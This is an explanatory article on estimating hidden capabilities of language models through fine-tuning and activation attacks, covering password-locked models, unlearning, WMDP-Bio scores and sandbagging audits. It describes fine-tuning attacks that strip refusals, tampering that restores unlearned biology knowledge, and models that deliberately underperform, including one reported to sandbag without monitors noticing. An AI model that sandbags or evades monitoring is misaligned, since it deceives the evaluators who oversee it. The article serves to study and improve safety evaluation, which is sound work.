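# Using fine-tuning and activation attacks to estimate the hidden capabilities and residual knowledge of language models

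## Weights, activations and the ways to change a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies, governments and academic researchers test these models for dangerous abilities, for instance in computer hacking or the biology of pathogens. In most tests, the tester prompts the model with a question and grades the reply. A poor reply can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester picked the wrong prompt, or that the developer trained the model to withhold the answer. Some evaluators therefore also change the model, either by training it a little further or by altering the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and then repeat the test. They treat the new score as a cautious estimate of the most anyone could get the model to do, or of the knowledge left in it after its developer tried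 to remove that knowledge.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (common words and fragments of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The list for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The network first looks up each token of the prompt in a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each row is a vector called the token's embedding, which in gpt-oss-120b consists of 2,880 numbers. A prompt of fifty tokens thus becomes fifty vectors, one for each position.

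These vectors then pass through a series of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has two parts, and each part computes a correction from the vectors and adds it to them, so that a vector *x* becomes *x* + *f*(*x*). One part, called attention, copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The other part processes each position separately. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a reference work on Neel Nanda's website, gives the example "The Eiffel Tower is in". At the position of "Tower", early layers can retrieve the landmark's location, Paris. Attention can then copy that information to the position of "in", where the model uses it to predict the next word.

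After the last layer, a second table turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

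A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of the two token tables and of the matrices inside the layers. Training sets them, and they don't change with the prompt. Gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, of which about 1.16 billion are in the two token tables (2 × 201,088 × 2,880). The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt. If we count only the running vector after each layer, the model computes 36 × 2,880 activations for each token, a little over 100,000.

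Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can change its activations without changing its weights. They run the network up to some layer, overwrite a vector, and let the remaining layers compute from the altered value. The embedding table is part of the weights, but the rows fetched from it for a prompt are activations, so an evaluator can overwrite those too.

### Training and fine-tuning

Developers first pre-train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the probability of the correct token. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises this probability, then repeats the process on the next piece of text. For gpt-oss-120b, this took trillions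 of tokens and, according to OpenAI, 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task, usually with far less computing. The steps are the same, only on different material. In the common case the material consists of pairs, a prompt *x* and a desired answer *y*, and training raises the sum

log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …

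over all the pairs. Each term is the log-probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired answer, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it requires somebody to supply the answers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes its own, a human rater or a program grades them, and the update makes the well-graded ones more probable. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b this way, after pre-training, to reason through problems at length and to use tools such as a web browser. Reinforcement learning is useful to an evaluator who can check an answer but couldn't have written it. However, it can't reward an answer the model never writes, so it has to build on something the model already does at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can push a model towards text it would never have produced.

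Either method can update all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning and takes a lot of compute and memory for a big model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer resources and has since become standard. It freezes a weight matrix W₀, which has *d* rows and *k* columns, and adds two thin matrices, B with *d* rows and *r* columns and A with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is small. The layer then multiplies its input by W₀ + BA instead of W₀, and training changes only B and A. Since B is initially all zeros, training starts from exactly the original model.

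In GPT-3, the model Hu and colleagues used for their biggest experiments, such a matrix measures 12,288 on each side and holds about 151 million numbers. With *r* = 4, the two thin matrices together hold 98,304. Because they also left most of the network's matrices unchanged, the file that stores the result of the training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On their benchmarks, the adapted models did as well as fully fine-tuned ones or better. However, LoRA restricts what the change to each matrix can look like. This restriction loosens as *r* grows, and when *r* reaches the full size of the matrix, LoRA is roughly equivalent to full fine-tuning.

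Developers also use further training to make models safer. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model may well still have the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model while leaving the rest intact. If it works, the model lacks that knowledge even when a prompt gets past its refusals. Both safeguards usually change the weights through gradient steps, and an attacker could use the same kind of steps to try to undo the changes.

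### Who can change a model

A model's developer holds the weights and can do anything with them. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it the way a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) reports that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no such attacks, although Meta planned to publish the weights of both.

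Once the weights are public, anyone can change the model in the same ways its developer can. The gpt-oss-120b file is 60.8 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single large graphics processor. OpenAI can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say the defining difficulty of open-weight safety is that people downstream can alter any protection a developer builds into the model.

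The public can use a closed model only through a company's servers, but some companies let customers pay to fine-tune one. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer can then use the altered model without seeing its weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples undid the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights, or gets a copy from the thief, can change the model as freely as an open one.

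Outside evaluators often have less access than any of these people. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the weights, activations and gradients. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations are done with black-box access, so an independent tester of a closed model often can't run the attacks that a paying customer or a thief could.

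### Reading a capability score

All of these evaluators need a score that rises when a capability returns. Much of the research uses WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built with specialists in biosecurity, computer security and chemistry and described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its questions cover dual-use biology, which is useful in medicine but could also help an attacker. Each question has four options, and the evaluator counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's answer. Because the model doesn't have to write a reply, even one that strongly tends to refuse gets a score.

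A model that guesses at random will score 25% on average, so 25% is the effective zero of the scale. We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that a model has the answer to some questions and guesses blindly at the others. The 70% that Che and colleagues measured for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct would then mean that it has the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. Small differences near the bottom mean very little, because pure guessing on a test of 868 questions will score between about 22% and 28% nineteen times out of twenty.

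A model can also beat random guessing without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option on every WMDP-Bio question gives 46%. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 25% to 46%, the model may have learned only to prefer long answers. They therefore use two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other language models failed to answer correctly when shown the options without the question. The other never shows the model the options side by side, and the evaluator separately measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

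The benchmark is called a "proxy" because Li and colleagues deliberately left out the most sensitive material and wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. To check whether these questions were a good substitute, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that experts had flagged as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on this private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This supports the choice of questions, but the benchmark still tests knowledge of facts. What somebody could accomplish with the model's help may also depend on reading images, using tools and putting many steps together in the right order. A low score is decent evidence that the model as it stands lacks the relevant knowledge, but a model that scores high may still be of little use to an attacker.

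### The prompt, the activations and the weights

An evaluator can try to raise such a score by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights. In an input-space attack, the evaluator searches for prompts that make the model show what it can do, without changing the model itself. In a latent-space attack, the evaluator adds a perturbation to the embeddings or to the vectors passed between layers while the model runs, using a search to find the perturbation that works best. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights by training the model further, either with LoRA or with full fine-tuning. Attacks on the activations or the weights are called model tampering attacks.

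One of the models that Che and colleagues tested shows how much the choice of where to intervene can matter. They started with the Llama model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio and applied an unlearning method called representation rerouting, which lowered its score to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best of five input-space attacks raised the score to 28%, while the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only use prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. The 66% score makes that hard to believe, but the strongest attacks included training on biology papers, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge was still in the weights and how much the attack added.

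## What a hidden capability is, and why prompting gives only a lower bound

The unlearned Llama model scored 28% on WMDP-Bio with the best prompts and 66% after further training. Whether it had the missing knowledge all along depends partly on what we mean by having a capability.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues knew of no rigorous definitions, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gives informal ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under at least one "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

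Their example is translating single French words into English. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because a model that knows no French could then look the words up.

A capability is always hidden from somebody. If a developer trained a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, the capability would be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models to test whether fine-tuning could uncover the hidden capabilities.

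The dictionary is an easy case, but many real prompts fall between it and the translator, such as those containing five worked examples or a page of general advice on approaching the problem. Language models can pick up skills from material in the prompt, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that is partly competent at the components of a dangerous task might acquire the missing ones this way. It would be hard to tell whether such a model had the capability beforehand. One sensible check is to give the same prompt to a model known to lack the capability. If that model improves just as much, the improvement came from the material in the prompt.

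A string of text tailored to one multiple-choice question might simply push the model towards the correct letter, so Che and colleagues required each of their attacks to work across all the questions at once. A string that raises the score on hundreds of different questions has probably brought out knowledge that was already in the model.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes internet access among its techniques. A model with internet access can find a French dictionary. By the definition above, which covers only what the model itself possesses, the evaluator has arguably supplied the capability. But the risk comes from the model together with whatever its user adds, and a malicious user has internet access too. An evaluator who cares about what that user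 could do should therefore count the higher score that the model gets with internet access.

The definition also leaves out capabilities that only fine-tuning can reach, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. It works for a closed model that people can only prompt, but it is too narrow for a model with public weights. If no prompt gets the unlearned Llama model much above 28%, then by this definition the model doesn't have the biology knowledge, even if an hour of training would restore most of it. Researchers who study unlearning therefore ask about residual knowledge, which is any information still recoverable from the weights, whether or not a prompt can reach it.

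### The lower-bound argument

One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability is very hard, because even after a thousand prompts fail, the next might work. This argument has three premises.

A model's score depends on the prompt. HELM, a testing framework, normally gives every model the same fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Shah and Chaudhari, 2025) tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five other prompting methods. Better prompting raised scores by 6% on average and changed the ranking of the models on five of the seven benchmarks.

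The second premise is that an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², possible strings of 20 tokens. Che and colleagues note that this is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe. A computer testing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Real prompts can be thousands of times longer than 20 tokens.

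The argument also needs a third premise, that an evaluator can't infer from the prompts already tried how well untried ones would do. There is no theory for predicting which prompts will work best, whereas engineers can work out the worst loads for a bridge without testing every possible combination of vehicles. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible.

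The conclusion is a simple inequality. Let *S*(*p*) be the model's score with prompt *p*, let *T* be the set of prompts that the evaluator tried and let *P* be the set of all reasonable prompts. Since *T* is a part of *P*,

max *S*(*p*) over *T* ≤ max *S*(*p*) over *P*.

The best score found is a lower bound on the best score possible, but we can't tell from this argument how big the gap is.

The inequality holds exactly for a model's true average scores, but a measured score also depends on luck. If a model guesses blindly on 868 four-option questions, and guesses afresh for each of a hundred prompts, the best score will typically be nearly 29%, although the model is only guessing. If an evaluator could try all 10¹⁰² strings, luck alone would produce a best score of about 60%. The evaluator therefore has to choose the best prompt using one set of questions and measure its score on another,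 because otherwise the "lower bound" can exceed the model's true capability. Che and colleagues set aside 64 biology questions for the attacks that searched for a prompt or a perturbation.

### How close skilled prompting comes

One objection is that almost all of the 10¹⁰² strings are gibberish, so a skilled evaluator can ignore them and try the few approaches that tend to work. If the score stops rising after that, it is probably close to the maximum.

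Prompting may well find nearly all of a model's capabilities when nobody has suppressed any of them, and there is decent evidence for this. In Shah and Chaudhari's experiments, asking the model to reason step by step gave the largest gain for the resources it used, and more elaborate methods added little. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to improve agents built on GPT-4 with better prompts, better tools and more computing. Their score on a mixed set of tasks rose by only 8 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Che and colleagues also attacked the original Llama model, before any unlearning. The best input-space attack raised its WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it to just 71%.

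However, evaluators have often stopped too early. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 includes a test of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo initially solved 5% of these problems. A later team, Project Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then solved 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

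*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives a more recent example, from part of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. Anthropic measured 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the successor, Sonnet 3.7, but another evaluator, METR, had already got 0.51 out of Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models, so anyone who took Anthropic's figures as the models' limits would have badly underestimated them.

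The best-documented case comes from AISI, which changed only how much text a model could process and produce before being cut off. AISI measures cyber capability with an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It had published a trend for this measure using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and warned that the limit might be too low. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens. The estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one particular model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimated trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

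*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost only about $10. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, without levelling off.

The study with Irregular covered only cyber tasks, and its samples were too small for precise success rates. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than one that is still rising, but it shows only that more of the same effort doesn't help. A different method still might, as with GPT-4 Turbo, whose jump from 5% came from a different scaffold.

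A more careful version of the objection is that the evaluator only needs a better prompt than any attacker will find, not the best possible one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists they stand in for. Similarly, the EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to match the elicitation abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

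This seems right to me as a standard for a closed model, but only for a while.

 

Attackers can read published research, and their methods keep improving after an evaluation ends. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test every few months and add safeguards if the score rises, which isn't possible once the weights are public. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may not match a state with large resources and specialist staff. METR considers it hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling could achieve with a widely used model, even if nobody can steal the weights.

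Skilled prompting also depends on better prompts producing better answers, and training can break that link. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) deliberately hid capabilities in models and then tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but when they used their most robust hiding method on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the capability. How far we can trust a search over prompts therefore depends on why the model's score is low.

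### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose a model scores 25% on a four-option test, the same as guessing, and the evaluator's set-up is sound. The score has four main explanations.

The model may lack the capability, perhaps because the subject was missing from its training text or because the model is too small to have learned it. Its preferences among the four letters are then unrelated to the right answer.

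A model may refuse to answer even though it has the knowledge. In a test with written answers, a grader gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. In a four-option multiple-choice test, if the evaluator fills in a random letter for each refusal, a model that refuses every question scores about 25%. Scoring by logits, as in WMDP-Bio, avoids most of this problem, but it can't be used when the task is to write a program or carry out a long plan.

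Unlearning may have suppressed the capability. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the Llama model that originally scored 70%, and the resulting models scored between 24% and 32%. We would see scores in that range if the training had erased the knowledge, but also if the knowledge were still in the weights and the training had only stopped it from affecting the output.

Finally, the model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It can choose wrong answers to questions it is able to answer correctly, or ignore the questions and pick letters at random.

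The four explanations can produce the same score because a benchmark records only the model's answers. But they have very different consequences. A model that refuses may answer if prompted differently, whereas one that lacks the knowledge must first be taught it. A sandbagging model could use its full capability later without an attacker's help.

A score can reveal hidden knowledge when it is far below chance. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use a test with two options per question. A patient who can't remember will get about half the answers right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this idea on three small language models, which were told to underperform deliberately on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options,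 so guessing would score 10%.

None of the twelve results was significantly below 10%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, scored lower (in law, for example, it fell from 26.4% to 15.6%), but mostly because it favoured options E and F regardless of which answer was right. Those two options made up 58% of its answers. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely option, one of the other models fell to 2.4% in economics, so it could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific enough. So although a score far below chance is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, a score near chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. These were small models following an explicit instruction, and a more capable model might behave differently.

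The word "sandbagging" suggests a model that works out that a low score would serve its goals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) call this strategic underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They use "conditional underperformance" for a model that does worse in some circumstances than it could, for whatever reason. A password-locked model underperforms conditionally, which requires no goals or plans.

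Taylor and colleagues describe several ways a model could come to underperform. A dishonest developer could train it to fail a safety test. A developer could also make it underperform by accident, either through shallow unlearning that hides a capability without removing it or by training it not to refuse. If that training penalises only explicit refusals, the model might learn to give poor answers instead. The evaluator would then see fewer refusals and might wrongly attribute the remaining failures to a lack of ability.

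It isn't clear how often models sandbag strategically outside experiments, but at least one model can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which the model could underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it.

Models also underperform in less dramatic ways. Redwood Research mentions models that imitate what a person would write when the models could do better by another method. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. These models had learned from human text that such answers fit the context. They weren't refusing or, as far as anyone knows, pursuing a goal.

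### Capability and propensity

Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Refusal and sandbagging are matters of propensity. A model that can write a working exploit but declines 99 of 100 requests to do so has high capability and low propensity. Che and colleagues tested capability with WMDP-Bio and used a separate grader to measure how often refusal-trained models complied with harmful requests.

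The line between the two isn't sharp. A Redwood Research author says they don't know how to draw it precisely and uses a practical definition instead, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. This treats capability as a ceiling on behaviour, which is hard to establish with a test that yields only lower bounds.

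Whether a model can do a task depends on how many tries we allow and on who can recognise a success. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, a single test will almost certainly record a failure, but 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. One success may be enough for an attacker attempting a hacking task, because they can check whether the exploit works. An attacker seeking advice on a biology experiment gains much less if they can't tell the one good answer from the 99 bad ones.

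Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on the threat. A malicious user supplies the bad intentions and will work to overcome the model's refusals, so evaluators mainly need to know what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model acting on its own is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit. Propensity then matters a great deal, and they see no reliable way to measure it.

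Changing a model helps evaluators measure its capabilities, but not its willingness to use them. If an evaluator trains a model to answer every question and its score rises, the new score is evidence of what the original model could be made to do. The altered model's willingness to answer is very little evidence of how often the original would have answered, because the training removed its reluctance.

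## Fine-tuning tested on models whose hidden capability is known

Researchers first used fine-tuning attacks to remove refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 mentioned earlier, which cost less than $0.20. They did the same to Meta's Llama 2, and found that even harmless training data weakened both models' refusals, though less than the attack did. Both models are now long out of date, but the experiment still matters because a handful of examples undid safety training that had used thousands or millions.

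Qi and colleagues measured what the altered models would write. Measuring capability is harder because nobody knows a model's true capability in advance. If fine-tuning raises a model's score on a programming test from 30% to 50%, the hidden capability may have been 50%, or it may have been 80%, in which case the attack recovered only 20 of the 50 missing points.

Researchers know of only a few natural cases of hidden capabilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues hid a known capability in a model and measured how much of it fine-tuning could find. Chemists check their instruments similarly, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing how much the instrument detects.

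### How a password lock works

The recipe needs two policies, or rules for producing answers, which Greenblatt and colleagues call the strong policy and the weak policy. Here each policy is usually just a model. For the strong policy, they trained a model with about 7 billion weights to be as good as possible at the task. For the weak policy, they usually trained a model with 1 billion weights to imitate the strong one. The small model often didn't attempt the task without this training, but after it the model made real attempts, though mostly poor ones.

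They then trained a fresh copy of the larger model on a mixture of two kinds of pairs:

(*x*, weak answer to *x*) and (password + *x* + password, strong answer to *x*),

where *x* is a problem and the password is an innocuous sentence. The result is a password-locked model. It answers like the small model by default and like the strong policy when the password is present. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model learned to respond only to the right one.

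The experimenter now has two reference scores, a floor without the password and a ceiling with it. Next, the experimenter plays an auditor who has never heard of the password, fine-tunes the locked model and tests it again. The share of the hidden capability that the attack recovered is

(score after the attack − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 10%, the ceiling 50% and the new score 42%, the attack would have recovered 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The experimenters used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so the model couldn't score well by memorising solutions.

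Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models with known hidden capabilities in 2024, using four realistic tasks. The models had to write programs, solve competition mathematics problems, explain what was wrong with a faulty program, and answer questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects.

### What a few demonstrations recovered

The first attack was supervised fine-tuning on good answers, called demonstrations. On tasks that required a long answer, training many times on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of the gain must have come from ability already in the weights.

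Fine-tuning needed a few hundred demonstrations on MMLU, probably because each one contains very little information. The right letter out of four provides at most two bits, and a model can memorise a short list of letters without changing how it answers other questions. By contrast, every token of a complete program shows the model what kind of answer the trainer wants.

An auditor may have good answers for only some questions, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried unlocking one part of a task with demonstrations from another. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one subject or difficulty level unlocked the rest completely. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either one raised the score on the other. On MMLU the transfer was usually good but varied by subject. Most of these results held even when each domain had its own password, although those locks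 were worse. One explanation they offer is that the model represents "give the true answer" more readily than "give the true answer in biology", so training on one subject pushes it towards true answers on every subject.

On code critiques, fine-tuning on reference critiques quickly improved the locked model's score, but the score levelled off well below the ceiling, however many critiques the experimenters added. They think the reference critiques didn't match the hidden skill. The strong policy had learned to write critiques by reinforcement learning and had become better than supervised training on the reference critiques could make it. When the experimenters used the strong policy's own critiques as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling.

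A real auditor doesn't have the strong policy's answers. The auditor also doesn't know the ceiling, so if the curve rose and then flattened, fine-tuning would seem to have recovered the full capability. In this experiment, a good part of the capability was still hidden after the curve flattened.

### Poor demonstrations and no demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tested a weak teacher by fine-tuning their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an early Meta model that often got the problems wrong. The unlocked models did better than Llama-7B, probably because its mistakes were hard to imitate. But they often ended far below the ceiling, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap.

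In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions such a test can support. If Claude 3 had been hiding abilities that the earlier model lacked, the demonstrations might have brought out only part of them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher's demonstrations if there is a way to grade the model's answers. In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the locked model attempts 640 problems, a program grades the attempts, and the model trains on the best 64. The updated model then attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats for up to 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques.

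Reinforcement learning worked only when the locked model already succeeded occasionally. In a round of 640 attempts, a model that solves one problem in a hundred will produce about six correct answers to learn from, while one that solves one in ten thousand has only a 6% chance of producing any. The small model behind the weak policy was very bad at mathematics, so a locked model that imitated it rarely found a correct solution, and reinforcement learning did worse in mathematics. When the experimenters trained a locked model to output random tokens by default, it produced practically no correct answers to reinforce.

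Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations and then switching to reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations got the model to a level where it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning on its graded answers then improved it further. This is probably the best approach in the paper for an auditor who can grade answers but can't write excellent ones.

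### Circuit-broken models and the ranking of methods

An ordinary password lock may be too easy to bypass. To make test models that resist elicitation better, Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit breaking, a form of training that pushes a model's internal activations away from their original values. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes the result as representation rerouting on top of a password lock. Che and colleagues' unlearned Llama model was also trained with representation rerouting, so these test models are closer to models with real suppressed knowledge than plain password-locked models are.

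The researchers compared fine-tuning with three methods that take less compute. Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples in the prompt. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs, to try to make it show its full capability.

Fine-tuning was the most effective method, followed by few-shot prompting and prefilling, and then steering. Few-shot prompting and prefilling could recover the hidden capability on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction even from the circuit-broken models, especially when combined. Steering failed on those questions. On the programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's capability. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

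The difference between the two tasks is a reason not to rely on multiple-choice results alone. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a few solved examples may be enough to get the model to answer correctly, whereas writing a working program requires it to stay in its capable mode for hundreds of tokens. Most of the abilities that evaluators worry about, such as carrying out a cyberattack, are more like writing a program.

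Steering may have come last more because of the version Hofstätter and colleagues used than because of a weakness in activation methods generally. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* claims that a newer activation method does as well as fine-tuning. The method compares a model's activations when it underperforms with its activations when it answers honestly, using about 40 pairs. For a password-locked model, the honest activations come from running it with the password. An auditor who had the password wouldn't need the method, so its practical value depends on whether the auditor can find another situation where the model tries its best. The paper also calls the circuit-broken model the "robustness boundary" of the approach.

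*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also works on activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It covers four kinds of lock, installed in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights by prompting, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. With every lock, though, some text in the prompt still switches the capability on and off.

Fine-tuning is still the baseline that new methods have to beat. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one. The paper tests its own method on the two kinds of model that Hofstätter and colleagues built. Reusing these models makes results comparable, but it also means that the field is tuning its methods to a small set of artificial ways to hide capabilities.

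### An audit without the answer key

In the experiments so far, the people who attacked the models knew that a capability was hidden and how large it was. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, mostly at AISI, ran an experiment without giving the attackers this information. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. A second team, the auditors, had to identify which models underperformed and on which tests, without knowing how the first team had made the models.

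The exercise required the two underperforming models to have the hidden capability, so the rules said each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with a password on at least one test. The difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. The three benign models had to stay within five points of the models they came from, because a bigger drop might have been hidden underperformance. The table gives the scores that Taylor and colleagues report for the two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, which both came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

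| Model and test | Without password | With password | Original Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Cedar, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Cedar, programming (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Oak, hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 28% | 41% | 56% |

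The auditors first worked without training the models. They read transcripts, examined activations and tried a range of prompts, and they classified one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled them in particular, because some prompts that should have made no difference, including Bible verses, raised the scores of benign models as much as those of the underperforming ones. The auditors ended this phase confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

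They then got permission to fine-tune on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. They used only one per test, expecting that a single example would unlock a hidden capability without teaching a benign model much. For each test, they took one successful transcript on a problem that the model found hard, trained on it repeatedly and kept the version with the biggest gain. Cedar's scores jumped, with larger gains on the tests where it had been underperforming more, and on every test it ended up scoring higher than it had with the password. The auditors raised their estimate of the probability that Cedar was underperforming from 25% to 96%.

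They ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues did this training after the game, and one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, whereas the password had raised it by only 13. This brought Oak's score to roughly 63%, higher than the original Llama model's.

The score with the password is therefore not a true ceiling, because it is only the best score that one particular prompt produces, and the training that installed the lock can damage the capability underneath, as Oak's 41% against the original 56% suggests. Part of the overshoot may also be luck, since the version kept was the one that scored best on the test. The rest could be ability that the password didn't release or something the demonstration taught, and this experiment can't separate the two.

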